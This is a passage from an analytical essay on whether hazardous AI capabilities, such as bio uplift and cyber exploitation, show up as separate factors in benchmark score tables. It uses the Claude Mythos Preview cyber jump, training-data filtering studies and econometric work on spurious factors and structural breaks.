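On the hazard-specific questions, 11 of the 12 models scored lower than on the full set, by up to 7.3 points, and the ranking of the models barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.93). On the enabling questions, the largest drop was 16.8 points, for Claude 3 Haiku. A drop alone could just mean that the enabling questions are harder, but the size of the drop also differs between models, as it would if those questions measured a separate ability.

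| Model | All 3,773 questions | 304 hazard-specific | 138 enabling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67.5% | 60.2% | 50.7% |
| GPT-4o | 68.1% | 69.4% | 63.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 82.2% | 75.7% | 67.4% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 79.6% | 79.3% | 78.3% |

Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o are less than a point apart on the full set but 13 points apart on the enabling questions. Kimi K3 scores higher than DeepSeek V4-Pro on the full set but 11 points lower on the enabling questions.

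However, these are the most striking pairs, and 138 questions is a small sample. Across all 12 models, the full-set and enabling scores correlate at 0.85, which leaves 28% of the variance in the enabling scores unexplained. The scatter around the best-fitting line has a standard deviation of 4.7 points, and chance in which 138 questions were on the test could produce about 4 points by itself. DeepSeek V4-Pro lies nearly 9 points above the line, which is suggestive, but one such result among 12 models could easily be chance.

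The split between biology and chemistry gives a much clearer signal, because each subject has more than 1,800 questions. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.8, biology accuracy fell from 84.7% to 78.4%, while chemistry accuracy rose from 71.2% to 78.6%. Both changes are about five times their standard errors. A single ability that governed both subjects could not have moved them in opposite directions. However, the scores may not reflect knowledge alone, because FUSE counts an empty reply as a wrong answer. In its separate multi-turn test, both models returned nothing in more than three-quarters of the turns, probably because of filtering by the provider.

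### Removing a subject from the training data

Training experiments can change one kind of knowledge and leave the rest alone, which isn't possible with a table of released models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on the same amount of text. For some of them, they first removed documents related to biological threats. Their strictest filter removed any document with at least two terms from a keyword list, which was about 8% of the main training set.

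The unfiltered model reached about 50% on WMDP's biology questions, where guessing gives 25%. The filtered models scored low on this hazardous knowledge, and O'Brien and colleagues observed no loss in unrelated abilities. The filtered models also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of threat-related text.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed single tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. Their models, with up to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous abilities, so the researchers used medical knowledge as a stand-in. After filtering, the largest models scored near chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss on general questions in biology, other sciences or non-scientific subjects. On medical text, they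 performed about as well as an unfiltered model would if trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. The effect grew with model size, which is some reason to expect it in larger models.

These results are hard to reconcile with a strictly deep view, because a developer can evidently lower one kind of score without changing closely related ones. But the filters removed knowledge, and O'Brien and colleagues found that the filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, for example from a search tool. General reasoning ability seems to carry over to the hazardous subject once the facts are available, much as the deep view would predict. The results best fit a mixed picture in which reasoning is broadly shared and facts are learned separately.

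The experiments also show why a hazardous skill can be separable from general ability in principle and still not appear as a factor, since factor analysis detects only differences among the models in the table. If every developer trains on roughly the same biology text, hazardous knowledge will follow general ability almost perfectly. The correlation would weaken once some developers filtered heavily or trained on specialised biology data. The filtering studies provide direct evidence only about models that know less than their general ability predicts. Safety testers worry more about models that can do more than predicted, and lowering a score selectively doesn't prove that a developer could raise it just as selectively.

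### From test scores to laboratory work

Even a well-measured hazard score may predict harm poorly. Ho and Berg argue that a low score is good evidence that a model adds little risk, but that a high score is ambiguous because question-and-answer tests leave out most of the difficulties of real work, such as the need for hands-on skill and access to a laboratory.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in the trial that the CSIS guide cites, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Participants worked without human guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its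 genetic sequence.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Models were already doing very well on written tests when the trial began. OpenAI's o3, released two months earlier, outscored 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

So few people finished that the trial could have missed a sizeable effect. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The AI group tended to do better on other measures. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. An analysis they added afterwards, pooling all the tasks, estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task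 by about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

The models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but often gave them incorrect sequences and reagents for molecular cloning. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. The trial ended in August 2025, and the best virology scores have risen since, so current models could help more than the trial found.

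## What happened when a model's cyber ability jumped in 2026?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and limited access to partners who would use it to secure their own software. In the system card, which reports its tests of the model, Anthropic calls the model "a step-change in vulnerability discovery and exploitation". This is close to the random-matrix examples, where a single model has an extra ability that only a few benchmarks measure. Detection is fairly easy in this case because Anthropic announced which ability to look for. It is harder to determine whether someone watching only a general score would have noticed the change.

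### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a general score that Epoch AI computes from 41 benchmarks. Its predicted score for model m on benchmark b is

1 / (1 + exp(−β(b)[C(m) − D(b)])),

where β(b) is a slope, C(m) stands for the capability of the model and D(b) for how difficult the benchmark is. (Epoch AI writes the slope as α, which already stands for factor strength here.) A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. As β(C − D) goes from 0 to 1, the predicted score rises from 50% to 73%. Going from 3 to 4 only raises it from 95% to 98%.

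This is a one-factor model with an S-shaped curve applied to its output, and the slope corresponds to a loading. The model is fitted to whatever scores exist, so it can compare two AI models that have no benchmark in common, provided other models' scores link them. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results per model and sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI estimates that the highest value on this scale has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024.

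The index gives each model a single capability number, so a narrow skill can show up only by moving that number. Epoch AI's pool of benchmarks also contains almost no cybersecurity tests. Suppose two of the 41 benchmarks were cyber tests, all 41 had equal weight, and a model was seven months ahead of the trend on those two and exactly on it elsewhere. Seven months of progress is 8.2 points, so the model's capability number would rise by 8.2 × 2/41 = 0.4 points, or about ten days of ordinary progress. That is far smaller than the 90% interval for a recent model, which is roughly five points wide.

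### Adding cyber benchmarks

Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes a version of the index for each of several domains. For mathematics and software engineering, Epoch keeps the difficulties and slopes from the general fit and re-estimates each model's capability from that domain's benchmarks alone. The general pool has too few cyber tests for this, so for the Cyber ECI, Epoch first adds 34 more and refits everything together. It then holds the difficulties and slopes fixed and finds the capability that best fits each model's cyber scores.

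The difference between a model's Cyber ECI and its general ECI is in effect a residual, averaged over benchmarks chosen by subject. It resembles the test on named benchmarks, which could detect a much smaller shift than principal components could. But Epoch AI rescales every domain index to rise at the same overall pace as the general one, so the Cyber ECI would look the same even if cyber ability had grown twice as fast as everything else for years. A sudden jump by one model would still show.

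Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) applied a modified version of this method to about fifteen cyber benchmarks in June. It put Mythos Preview seven months ahead of the straight-line trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out sixteen days after the Mythos announcement, was about three months ahead (1 to 5). Much of Mythos Preview's improvement came from its scores on ExploitBench, ExploitGym, a set of smart-contract tests, and simulated networks built by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

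The data behind these estimates are uneven. Epoch AI read some scores off published charts, and others came from developers or a security company with private tests. Some tests counted only a first attempt, while others counted a success in any of eight, twelve or sixteen attempts. The wide interval is probably appropriate for such mixed data.

### What the general score would have shown

Epoch AI's table of general values has no entry for Mythos Preview, probably because Anthropic restricted access to the model. Anthropic did so because of the model's cyber skills, so the entry is probably missing because of the ability an analyst would want to detect.

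*How good is Mythos?*, a sceptical analysis from May 2026, used Epoch AI's public code and scores from the system card to estimate the missing value. The result was 160.35, about one month ahead of the general trend, with a range from one month behind to 3.7 months ahead. Replacing a flawed software benchmark with a better one and adding a few benchmarks that Epoch AI leaves out raised the estimate to 161.5, or two months ahead.

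GPT-5.5's published value is 158.67. A straight line through the eleven record-setting models from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026 predicts 159.4 for its release date, so GPT-5.5 was slightly behind the trend. GPT-5.5 Pro, released the same day, was about two months ahead of the trend.

| Model | General index | Months ahead of general trend | Months ahead of cyber trend |
|---|---|---|---|
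| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | −0.6 | 3 (1 to 5) |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 2.1 | – |
| Mythos Preview | 160.4 (estimate) | 1 (−1 to 3.7) | 7 (3 to 13) |

If Mythos Preview had also been seven months ahead in general ability, its value would have been about 167. Claude Fable 5, which set the record in June, reached only 162.5. Nobody would have identified Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5 as a cyber risk from the general column.

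Anthropic had a better signal from its own version of the index, which it computes from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It fits one line to its earlier record-setting models and another to its later ones. The later line is between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep, depending on where it places the break. *How good is Mythos?* estimates that Mythos Preview was five to seven months ahead of the trend on this index.

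Some of that was Anthropic catching up with other developers, because its line includes only its own models. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was about 1.6 points below the line for all developers. Anthropic also warns that few of its benchmarks are hard enough to estimate the new model's value precisely, and that another reasonable selection of benchmarks could raise or lower it. Even if accurate, the internal index could show only that something had changed, so an analyst with no other evidence would have had no reason to check cyber skills before biology.

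### Why the jump was hard to see in the cyber scores too

In May, *How good is Mythos?* pooled the available cyber results and put Mythos Preview 0.75 months ahead of trend. The 90th percentile of that estimate was 2.6 months, below the lower end of the interval Epoch AI published a month later. By then, harder benchmarks had come out and testers had tried a stronger version of the model.

Several of the older tests could no longer separate the best models. Mythos Preview solved every Cybench challenge that Anthropic ran. Pimpale and colleagues had expected the best systems to reach 90% on Cybench around December 2026. CyberGym, which tests whether models can reproduce known vulnerabilities, was more misleading because its scores seemed to have room to rise. Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. *How good is Mythos?* treated this near-tie as the strongest evidence against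 a large jump.

Epoch AI suspects that CyberGym is essentially saturated at that level. Some of its task descriptions are too vague, and the prompt doesn't make clear that only the specified vulnerability counts. If the highest achievable score is 100%, the gap between the two models corresponds to a difference of 0.09 in β(C − D) under the logistic formula. If it were 85%, the same gap would correspond to a difference of 0.54, six times as large. That estimate would be very noisy, because solving a few more or fewer tasks would change it a lot.

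The existence of two versions of Mythos Preview also confused people. Some early results came from a checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through development) that performed about as well as GPT-5.5. Anthropic's partners received a stronger version in April. People who reported that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were tied were often right about the version they had data for.

Anthropic had also claimed simultaneous progress in finding unknown vulnerabilities and in developing working exploits for known ones. Most of Epoch AI's cyber benchmarks measure the second skill. In Anthropic's earlier work on the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 had produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded far more reliably on a formal version of that task with 250 trials. Almost every success relied on the same two bugs, so the trials covered fewer than 250 separate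 problems, but the model kept its lead when Anthropic removed those bugs.

No unsaturated public benchmark existed for finding vulnerabilities, and the indirect evidence is hard to interpret. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the search, and the number of discoveries depends on effort as well as skill. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms in curl, a widely used and heavily audited program that people had already scanned with other AI tools.

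A test by the security company XBOW held more things constant. Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. XBOW added that giving GPT-5.5 more time often achieved as much for less money. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding vulnerabilities, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was probably in raising fewer false alarms and judging better which findings were serious. A single "cyber" column would therefore average a skill that clearly jumped with one that may not have.

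### AISI's cyber ranges and doubling times

AISI began testing before Mythos and used the same tasks for several generations of models. Its cyber ranges are simulated networks in which a model must complete a long sequence of steps. The first, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the early checkpoint finished it in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. No model had finished it before, and the next best, Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

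AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the stronger version finished the range in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three. With only ten attempts each, two equally good models that had nine successes between them would split them at least this unevenly about 37% of the time. The second range, "Cooling Tower", gives clearer evidence of a difference, because the stronger version finished it three times and no other model ever had.

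AISI also estimates time horizons, which here means how long an expert would need for the tasks a model completes with 80% reliability. In November 2025, it estimated that time horizons on cyber tasks were doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had revised its estimate of the doubling time since late 2024 to 4.7 months. Leaving out any single model kept that estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

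Nobody can say how much the model's cyber ability jumped. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, so the tests put almost no upper limit on its time horizon. AISI had deliberately set a low limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. When it removed that limit, success rates were too high to calculate a horizon. The cyber ranges are also easier than real targets because they have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI declined to conclude that the model could attack well-defended systems.

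### A local jump or general progress?

On a local reading, Mythos Preview had more cyber skill than its general ability predicts, and this excess is the remainder u from the first section. Its cyber lead is about six months longer than its general lead. If both ranges are 90% intervals with independent errors, this gap has a standard error of about 2.9 months, calculated from the half of each interval nearer the other, so it is about two standard errors from zero. The same calculation for GPT-5.5 gives a gap of 3.6 months and a standard error of 1.9, so the local reading has moderate support from two developers' models.

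Principal components would have had little chance of finding this. In a full table of 200 models and 75 benchmarks (the 41 general ones plus the 34 cyber ones), they start to reflect one unusual model only when its expected z-score is about 11. The z-score here was only two. The intervals include uncertainty about the trends, but even if that uncertainty had halved the z-score, it would be only four without it.

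The alternative is that general ability improved steadily and cyber tests happened to magnify the improvement. Long attack sequences could easily do this. Suppose every step of The Last Ones is equally hard and an attempt ends at the first failure. Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps then corresponds to a 95.3% chance of success at each step, and the early Mythos checkpoint's 22 steps to 97.6%. Halving the failure rate per step, which a somewhat more careful and persistent model might do on any task, would account for the whole difference. (The same assumptions predict that Opus 4.6 should have finished about two of ten attempts, and it finished none, so they are only a rough guide.)

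In principle, the Cyber ECI allows for this. It gives a steep slope to a benchmark that magnifies general progress, so a strong score on that benchmark does not require special cyber ability. But estimating the slope requires scores between the test's floor and ceiling from models at several levels of ability. Few such scores existed for the newest benchmarks, which contributed much of Mythos Preview's lead, so the statistical adjustment is weakest for the benchmarks that showed the largest jump.

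Trends before April also suggest a shared cause. The cyber horizons measured by AISI were doubling every 4.7 months, and AISI calculated that the software horizons measured by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, were doubling every 4.2 months. Anthropic saw progress outside cyber too. On an unpublished machine-learning task, an early version of Mythos Preview rediscovered four of five key insights, while Opus 4.6 rediscovered two.

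The single-benchmark comparisons in *How good is Mythos?* suggest something between the two readings. Mythos Preview was roughly three months ahead of trend on SWE-bench Pro, a software-repair test, though it may have memorised some of the answers. It was about one month ahead on the academic questions of Humanity's Last Exam and on trend at operating a computer. Its lead was largest in exploit development, smaller in software and close to zero elsewhere, which looks like an advance in working with code. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) finds a software advantage in most generations of Claude, so it is not unusual in itself for a model to depart from the general index in one domain.

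The case shows that a general score can miss a jump in a dangerous skill. We can't estimate a detection rate from it, because people examined cyber results closely only after Anthropic told them to, and nobody has counted the jumps that went unannounced. Two unusual models in one month also don't establish a cyber factor, which would have to show up across many models.

### The models that followed

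Later releases suggest that the gap has persisted, at least at Anthropic. Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, was only modestly better than Mythos Preview. On CyScenarioBench, a set of long end-to-end tasks, Mythos 5 scored 36.7%, Mythos Preview 29.2%, and Claude Opus 4.8 16.6%. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 matched or exceeded Mythos 5 and substantially outperformed Claude Opus 5 on almost every cyber evaluation. The Mythos models have thus been consistently better than the Opus models at cyber tasks, although they may simply be more capable in general.

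Epoch AI cautions that the Cyber ECI can lag behind the general index because it rests on its own joint fit, and results on its component benchmarks are a more current guide. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, one of the two new tests that had separated Mythos Preview from GPT-5.5 a few months earlier. Astra scored 39.0% on a version of ExploitBench rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, and 42.4% on ExploitGym. ExploitGym's developers estimate that only 60% to 70% of its tasks can be solved in the default setting. If that holds for Astra's run, the model solved roughly two-thirds of the solvable tasks, so the test can still measure a further jump.

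## What happens when models and benchmarks keep changing?

The detection thresholds in the earlier sections are based on the assumption that the models in a table are independent draws from one fixed population. This means that each ability varies as much among early models as among late ones, and each benchmark keeps the same loadings. Econometricians call data with constant statistical properties stationary. Tables of frontier models are far from stationary, because new models beat old ones at nearly everything, developers change what they train for, and benchmarks stop being useful. ExploitBench, for example, was useful for only a few months in 2026.

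### Progress alone makes scores correlate

Suppose virology and exploit development are unrelated abilities, so that among models released on the same day, a score on one doesn't help predict the other. Models improve steadily at both from year to year. Over the period the table covers, this improvement adds a variance of 4 to each benchmark's scores, and noise that is independent between the benchmarks adds 1, for a total of 5. Only the improvement is shared, so the covariance is 4. The two benchmarks correlate at 4/5 = 0.8 only because later models are better at both.

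In a table of twelve such benchmarks, the first component would explain 0.8 + 0.2/12 ≈ 82% of the standardised variance. In Zhu's table of twelve real benchmarks, it explained 79.4%. Zhu's factor remained after an adjustment for release date, so it probably isn't just an artefact of progress, but we can't infer that from the 79.4%.

Krakauer measured the effect of release date on the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks. A linear trend in release date explained 47% to 72% of the variance in each benchmark's scores. With that trend removed, all ten correlations between benchmarks were still positive, averaging 0.71, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%.

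The trend contributed more than this fairly small drop suggests. If release date explains 60% of the variance on every benchmark, it contributes 0.6 to each correlation, and the rest contributes 0.4 × 0.71 = 0.28. The total, 0.88, is close to the average correlation that a 90% first component implies. So about two-thirds of the original correlation came from later models being better at everything, and only the remaining third is evidence of a general ability.

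Epoch AI similarly warns that having few scores over a long period raises its own correlations, even for benchmarks on which current models differ.

### Factors in data that have none

Columns can produce a dominant component even if they share no trend. *Spurious Factors in Data with Local-to-Unit Roots* (Onatski and Wang, 2024) describes a 2009 simulation by the economist Harald Uhlig, who generated series that were independent of one another but moved as slowly as 245 real economic series. The "factors" in the simulated data explained so much of the variation that he first suspected an error in his code.

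Onatski and Wang (2021), in *Spurious Factor Analysis*, had already worked out why this happens for random walks, in which each value is the previous value plus an independent random step. A random walk moves slowly, so most of its variation over any period consists of long waves. The longest is half a cosine wave, which runs from one extreme at the start of the period to the other at the end. Every walk contains some of this wave, so principal components pick it out as if it were a common factor. The variance in the k-th wave is proportional to 1/(kπ)². These terms add up to 1/6, which makes the k-th component's share of the total variance

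6/(kπ)².

The first three components explain 61%, 15% and 7% of the variance. Standard criteria for the number of factors also indicate a few factors in such data. Parallel analysis would too, because shuffling each column destroys its order in time as well as its correlations with the other columns.

Random walks are an odd model of benchmark scores because about half of them end lower than they began. The first component would then have positive weights on some benchmarks and negative weights on others, but in Zeng and Papailiopoulos's matrix all 133 benchmarks have the same sign on it. A more realistic model is a set of unrelated abilities, each absent until some random date and present in every later model. If time runs from 0 to 1 and the dates are spread evenly, the fraction of abilities present at both of two dates s and t is the smaller of s and t. A random walk's covariance between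 those dates has the same form, so the components again have shares of 61%, 15% and 7%, but now every benchmark has the same sign on the first one. With standardised scores, the shares are 50%, 17% and 8%.

Epoch AI's first component captures about half the variance. Unrelated abilities that arrive one after another would produce the same figure, even if there were no general ability. They would also produce a second component separating benchmarks that models mastered early from those they mastered late. If the late ones included several cyber tests, an analyst could easily mistake this component for a cyber factor.

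The first component explains less of the variation when deviations fade instead of lasting forever (38% in one of Onatski and Wang's examples) and more when the series are smoother. In *Detecting Spurious Factor Models*, He and Zhang (2023) calculate a share of 96% for series whose rate of growth is itself a random walk. They also examined employment in 58 US sectors, where one component explains about 90% of the variation, and their test could not rule out that the component was spurious. Gonzalo and Pitarakis (2020) find that even mildly persistent series can create spurious relationships when those series make up only a small proportion of the data.

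One simple check is to plot a component against release date. A smooth wave suggests that the component may reflect only the order in which models came out, although a real ability can also rise smoothly. Models released at the same time provide better evidence. If some of them consistently score higher than others across many benchmarks, progress over time can't explain the difference. The positive correlations that remained after Krakauer removed the trend are evidence of this kind, although they come from only 19 models.

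### When loadings change

Suppose cyber scores used to rise with general ability at the same rate as other scores, and then began to rise faster because developers started training on security tasks. Breitung and Eickmeier (2009), in *Testing for structural breaks in dynamic factor models*, show that a change like this looks like an extra factor. Let a benchmark's loading be λ for models before the change and λ + b for models after it. Define f* as equal to f before the change and −f after it. Then

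x = (λ + b/2) f − (b/2) f* + e

gives λf + e for the earlier models and (λ + b)f + e for the later ones. If half the models come from each period, f and f* are uncorrelated, so an analysis of the whole table finds two factors where there was only one ability. In general, k breaks can turn r factors into (k + 1)r.

The effect can be large. Suppose there are 100 models and 40 benchmarks, all with a loading of 5 on general ability, and the loading on four cyber benchmarks rises to 7 for the later 50 models. Ignoring the sign, the extra factor has a loading of 1 on each of the four, so its size is 4. The general component absorbs some of this and leaves about 3.4, which is still more than five times the detection threshold of 0.63. The analyst would report a cyber factor, but its values would be misleading because the most capable new models would rank highest on it and the most capable old models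 would rank lowest. The factor would still be a useful warning that cyber scores had started to rise faster, but the analyst would have to examine the two periods separately to see this.

Breitung and Eickmeier found this pattern in 132 monthly US economic series, more than half of which showed a change in loadings in January 1984. A standard criterion selected seven factors for the whole period from 1960 to 2003, but only four for the years before the break and six for the years after. *Taxonomy and Estimation of Multiple Breakpoints in High-Dimensional Factor Models* (2025) uses the term pseudo-factors for what an analyst gets by ignoring such breaks.

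A change in how much the models differ in general ability does not add a factor to the table of scores. Koo, Wong and Zhong (2023), in *Disentangling Structural Breaks in Factor Models for Macroeconomic Data*, split any change in loadings into two parts. One part only stretches or mixes the existing factors, which is equivalent to changing the factors' variances, and adds no new factors. For example, if every benchmark's loading doubled, a table with one factor would still have one. The other part is unrelated to the old loadings and adds new factors.

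A change confined to a few hazard benchmarks would barely affect the estimate of general ability. *Consistent Factor Estimation in Dynamic Factor Models with Structural Instability* (Bates, Plagborg-Møller and colleagues, 2012) proves that principal components estimates converge at their usual rate when a single break affects at most on the order of √B columns. A general ranking therefore would not reveal that the hazard benchmarks had started to behave differently. In the paper's simulations, instability affected the estimated number of factors much more than the estimates of the factors themselves.

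### Did the general factor weaken in 2024?

To look for changes of this kind, Krakauer divided models into four periods and analysed the same four benchmarks in each: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K and MATH (mathematics), and HumanEval (coding). The last column below gives a rough estimate of the share that four unrelated benchmarks would produce by chance with the same number of models.

| Period | Models | First component's share | Share expected by chance |
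|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% | about 70% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% | about 50% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% | about 50% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% | about 60% |

The first component's share fell from 92% to 64%, and the ratio of its eigenvalue to the second fell from 15 to 1.8. Krakauer attributes this to the arrival of models trained to reason at length and suggests that a second factor may have appeared, but he says that four models are too few to confirm it. Four models scored on four unrelated benchmarks would produce similar figures by chance.

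Koo and colleagues' distinction suggests another explanation for the fall in the average correlation between benchmarks, from 0.90 in the second period to 0.43 in the last. If the loadings and the noise stayed the same, a 71% fall in the standard deviation of general ability would account for the whole change. The latest models' scores on these old tests may have been bunched near the top, too close together to produce a high correlation.

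When Krakauer added the models one at a time to a single table, the first component's share never fell below 90% and ended at 93.3%. Pooling the periods reintroduces the differences between early and late models, which hide any changes within each period. A test for a sudden change in this sequence placed one in early 2024 (p = 0.004). But each table differs from the previous one by only one model, and Krakauer notes that the test does not distinguish a gradual trend from a change in structure.

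Krakauer also looked for specialised abilities by subtracting the first component from the five-benchmark table. Seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24 across all ten, which he reads as specialisation that the general factor had concealed. But most of this pattern follows from arithmetic. The component gives the five benchmarks almost equal weight, so each model's five residuals must sum to nearly zero. If the residuals have similar variances, their average correlation must be about −1/4. Negative correlations are therefore expected even when there is no narrow ability to find. The positive correlations are more interesting. MATH and the science questions of GPQA Diamond correlated at 0.59 after the subtraction, although when Krakauer analysed the periods separately, this correlation fell from 0.92 in the second period to 0.13 in the third.

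### When the columns change

Epoch AI reports that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. Saturation weakens a factor before removing it. Under the logistic formula of Epoch's index, a small gain in ability changes a model's score p in proportion to p(1 − p), while the standard deviation of the noise from a limited number of questions is proportional to √(p(1 − p)). The loading, measured in noise standard deviations, is therefore also proportional to √(p(1 − p)). A benchmark on which models score 95% adds only 19% as much to the sum of squared loadings as one on which they score 50%, so it takes about five hazard benchmarks at 95% to replace one at 50%. A benchmark so hard that models score 5% adds equally little.

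Benchmark developers respond by building harder benchmarks, which start with no scores for older models. The rebuilt version of ExploitBench, for example, adds a new column to the score matrix, and only models tested on both versions can link it to the old column.

Two benchmarks may have few or no models in common. An edition of Epoch AI's index with models up to September 2025 used 1,123 scores for 147 models and 39 benchmarks, which fills about a fifth of the table. Its published data for three mathematics benchmarks include no model with scores on both GSM8K, an easy test, and FrontierMath, a very hard one, so there is no data for calculating the covariance between them. Only five models have scores on both GSM8K and the intermediate test, OTIS Mock AIME. Both tests measure mathematics, but the correlation between these models' scores is −0.11. All five scored near the top of the range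 on GSM8K (82% to 92%) and near the bottom on OTIS Mock AIME (1% to 7%).

Krakauer's table has scores in 42% of its cells. Coverage is 77% for MMLU but 21% for SWE-bench Verified, which is much newer. Only 19 of the 39 models have results on all five of his main benchmarks. Keeping only the complete rows therefore selects models from the few years when testers ran both the old and the new benchmarks.

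Scores can also be missing because of the ability they would have measured, as probably happened with Mythos Preview in Epoch AI's general index. If a skill is normally distributed and the top 5% of models have no score for it, the remaining scores have 19% less variance, so a few missing scores remove a substantial part of the signal.

### When an ability is new

An ability that no earlier model had is a more basic problem. Suppose an analyst knows each model's value f on the new ability and wants to estimate one benchmark's loading, which is how strongly its score responds to that ability. If the noise has variance one, the estimate has variance 1/Σf², summed over the models. Models without the ability have f = 0, so even a thousand of them provide no information about the loading. If the models with the ability all have f = 1, it takes 16 of them to reduce the standard error to 0.25. By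 then, the ability is widespread and the analysis is too late to serve as a warning.

The first models with a new ability also tend to be the most capable overall. If only the top tenth of models by general ability have the new ability, and general ability is normally distributed, the correlation between the two is 0.58, so the general factor accounts for about a third of the new ability's variance. We can't tell from the scores whether the new ability came with general skill (the deep explanation) or from targeted training (the contingent one).

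### What the remedies cost

The table compares several ways to reduce the effect of progress over time for 100 models released evenly over four years and tested on 40 benchmarks. As in the first example, unrelated abilities correlate at 0.8 before any correction.

| Method | Correlation left between unrelated abilities | Effective number of models | Detection threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.80 | 100 | 0.63 |
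| Subtract a straight line in release date | 0 if progress is steady | 99 | 0.64 |
| Analyse one year at a time | 0.20 | 25 | 1.26 |
| Subtract each quarter's average | 0.02 | 84 | 0.69 |
| Subtract each month's average | 0.00 | 52 | 0.88 |

Subtracting a straight line is easy, but it works only if progress is steady. For independent random walks, I calculate that it would still leave a spurious first component with 15/(4π²), or 38%, of the variance. It also removes part of the variance from any recent ability. If only the newest fraction p of models have the ability, the share removed is 3p(1 − p), which is 27% for the newest tenth and 75% for the newest half.

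A moving window requires fewer assumptions but discards most of the models. In the earlier examples, the narrow factor on four hazard benchmarks had a size of 1, which is above the threshold for the full table but below the one for a single year.

Comparing models from the same date avoids assumptions about the shape of the trend. With monthly averages, the narrow factor's predicted eigenvalue is 3.54 and the largest noise eigenvalue is 3.52, so nobody could reliably detect the factor. Quarterly averages seem the best choice because they remove nearly all the false correlation and lose only 16 models' worth of information.

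Economists often analyse changes instead of levels, and Onatski and Wang advise always comparing the two. For benchmarks, analysing changes would mean subtracting each model's scores from its successor's. The difference contains the noise of both models, so the noise variance doubles. Even if the narrow ability varied as much in the changes as in the levels, its size relative to the noise would fall from 1 to 0.5, and the number of models needed to reach the threshold would rise from 40 to 160.

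Hamilton, Ma and Xi (2026), in *Principal Component Analysis for a Mix of Stationary and Nonstationary Variables*, offer a more flexible method. They predict each series from its own past and look for factors in the forecast errors, which are stationary for many kinds of trend. With monthly data, they predict two years ahead from twelve consecutive values, which uses up the first 35 rows. This worked well in simulations with 50 years of data. For shorter samples, they recommend a shorter forecast horizon, because the overlapping two-year errors can create spurious factors. No developer has released nearly enough successive models to use the two-year version.

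None of these corrections deals with a change in loadings. Breitung and Eickmeier handle one by splitting the table at the break and analysing each part separately. In this example, that leaves 50 models on each side and raises the threshold to 0.89. Splitting isn't always worthwhile. Bates and colleagues cite a study of US data in which factors estimated from the whole period were preferable to those from the separate parts, despite clear evidence of a break.

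Comparing models within a quarter works best when one developer's models gain an ability before other developers' models do, because subtracting the quarter's average leaves the gap between them in the data. If every developer's new models gain the ability in the same quarter, the subtraction completely removes its effect on the scores.

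## What happens when the noise in benchmark scores is not independent?

After correcting for time trends, we still assume that the noise in each cell of the table is independent of the noise in every other cell. The test on named hazard benchmarks relies on this assumption, because averaging five residuals does not cancel errors they share. But errors are often correlated, because one grader may mark several benchmarks and one safety filter may block a model's answers on every biology test.

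### How much correlation the theory allows

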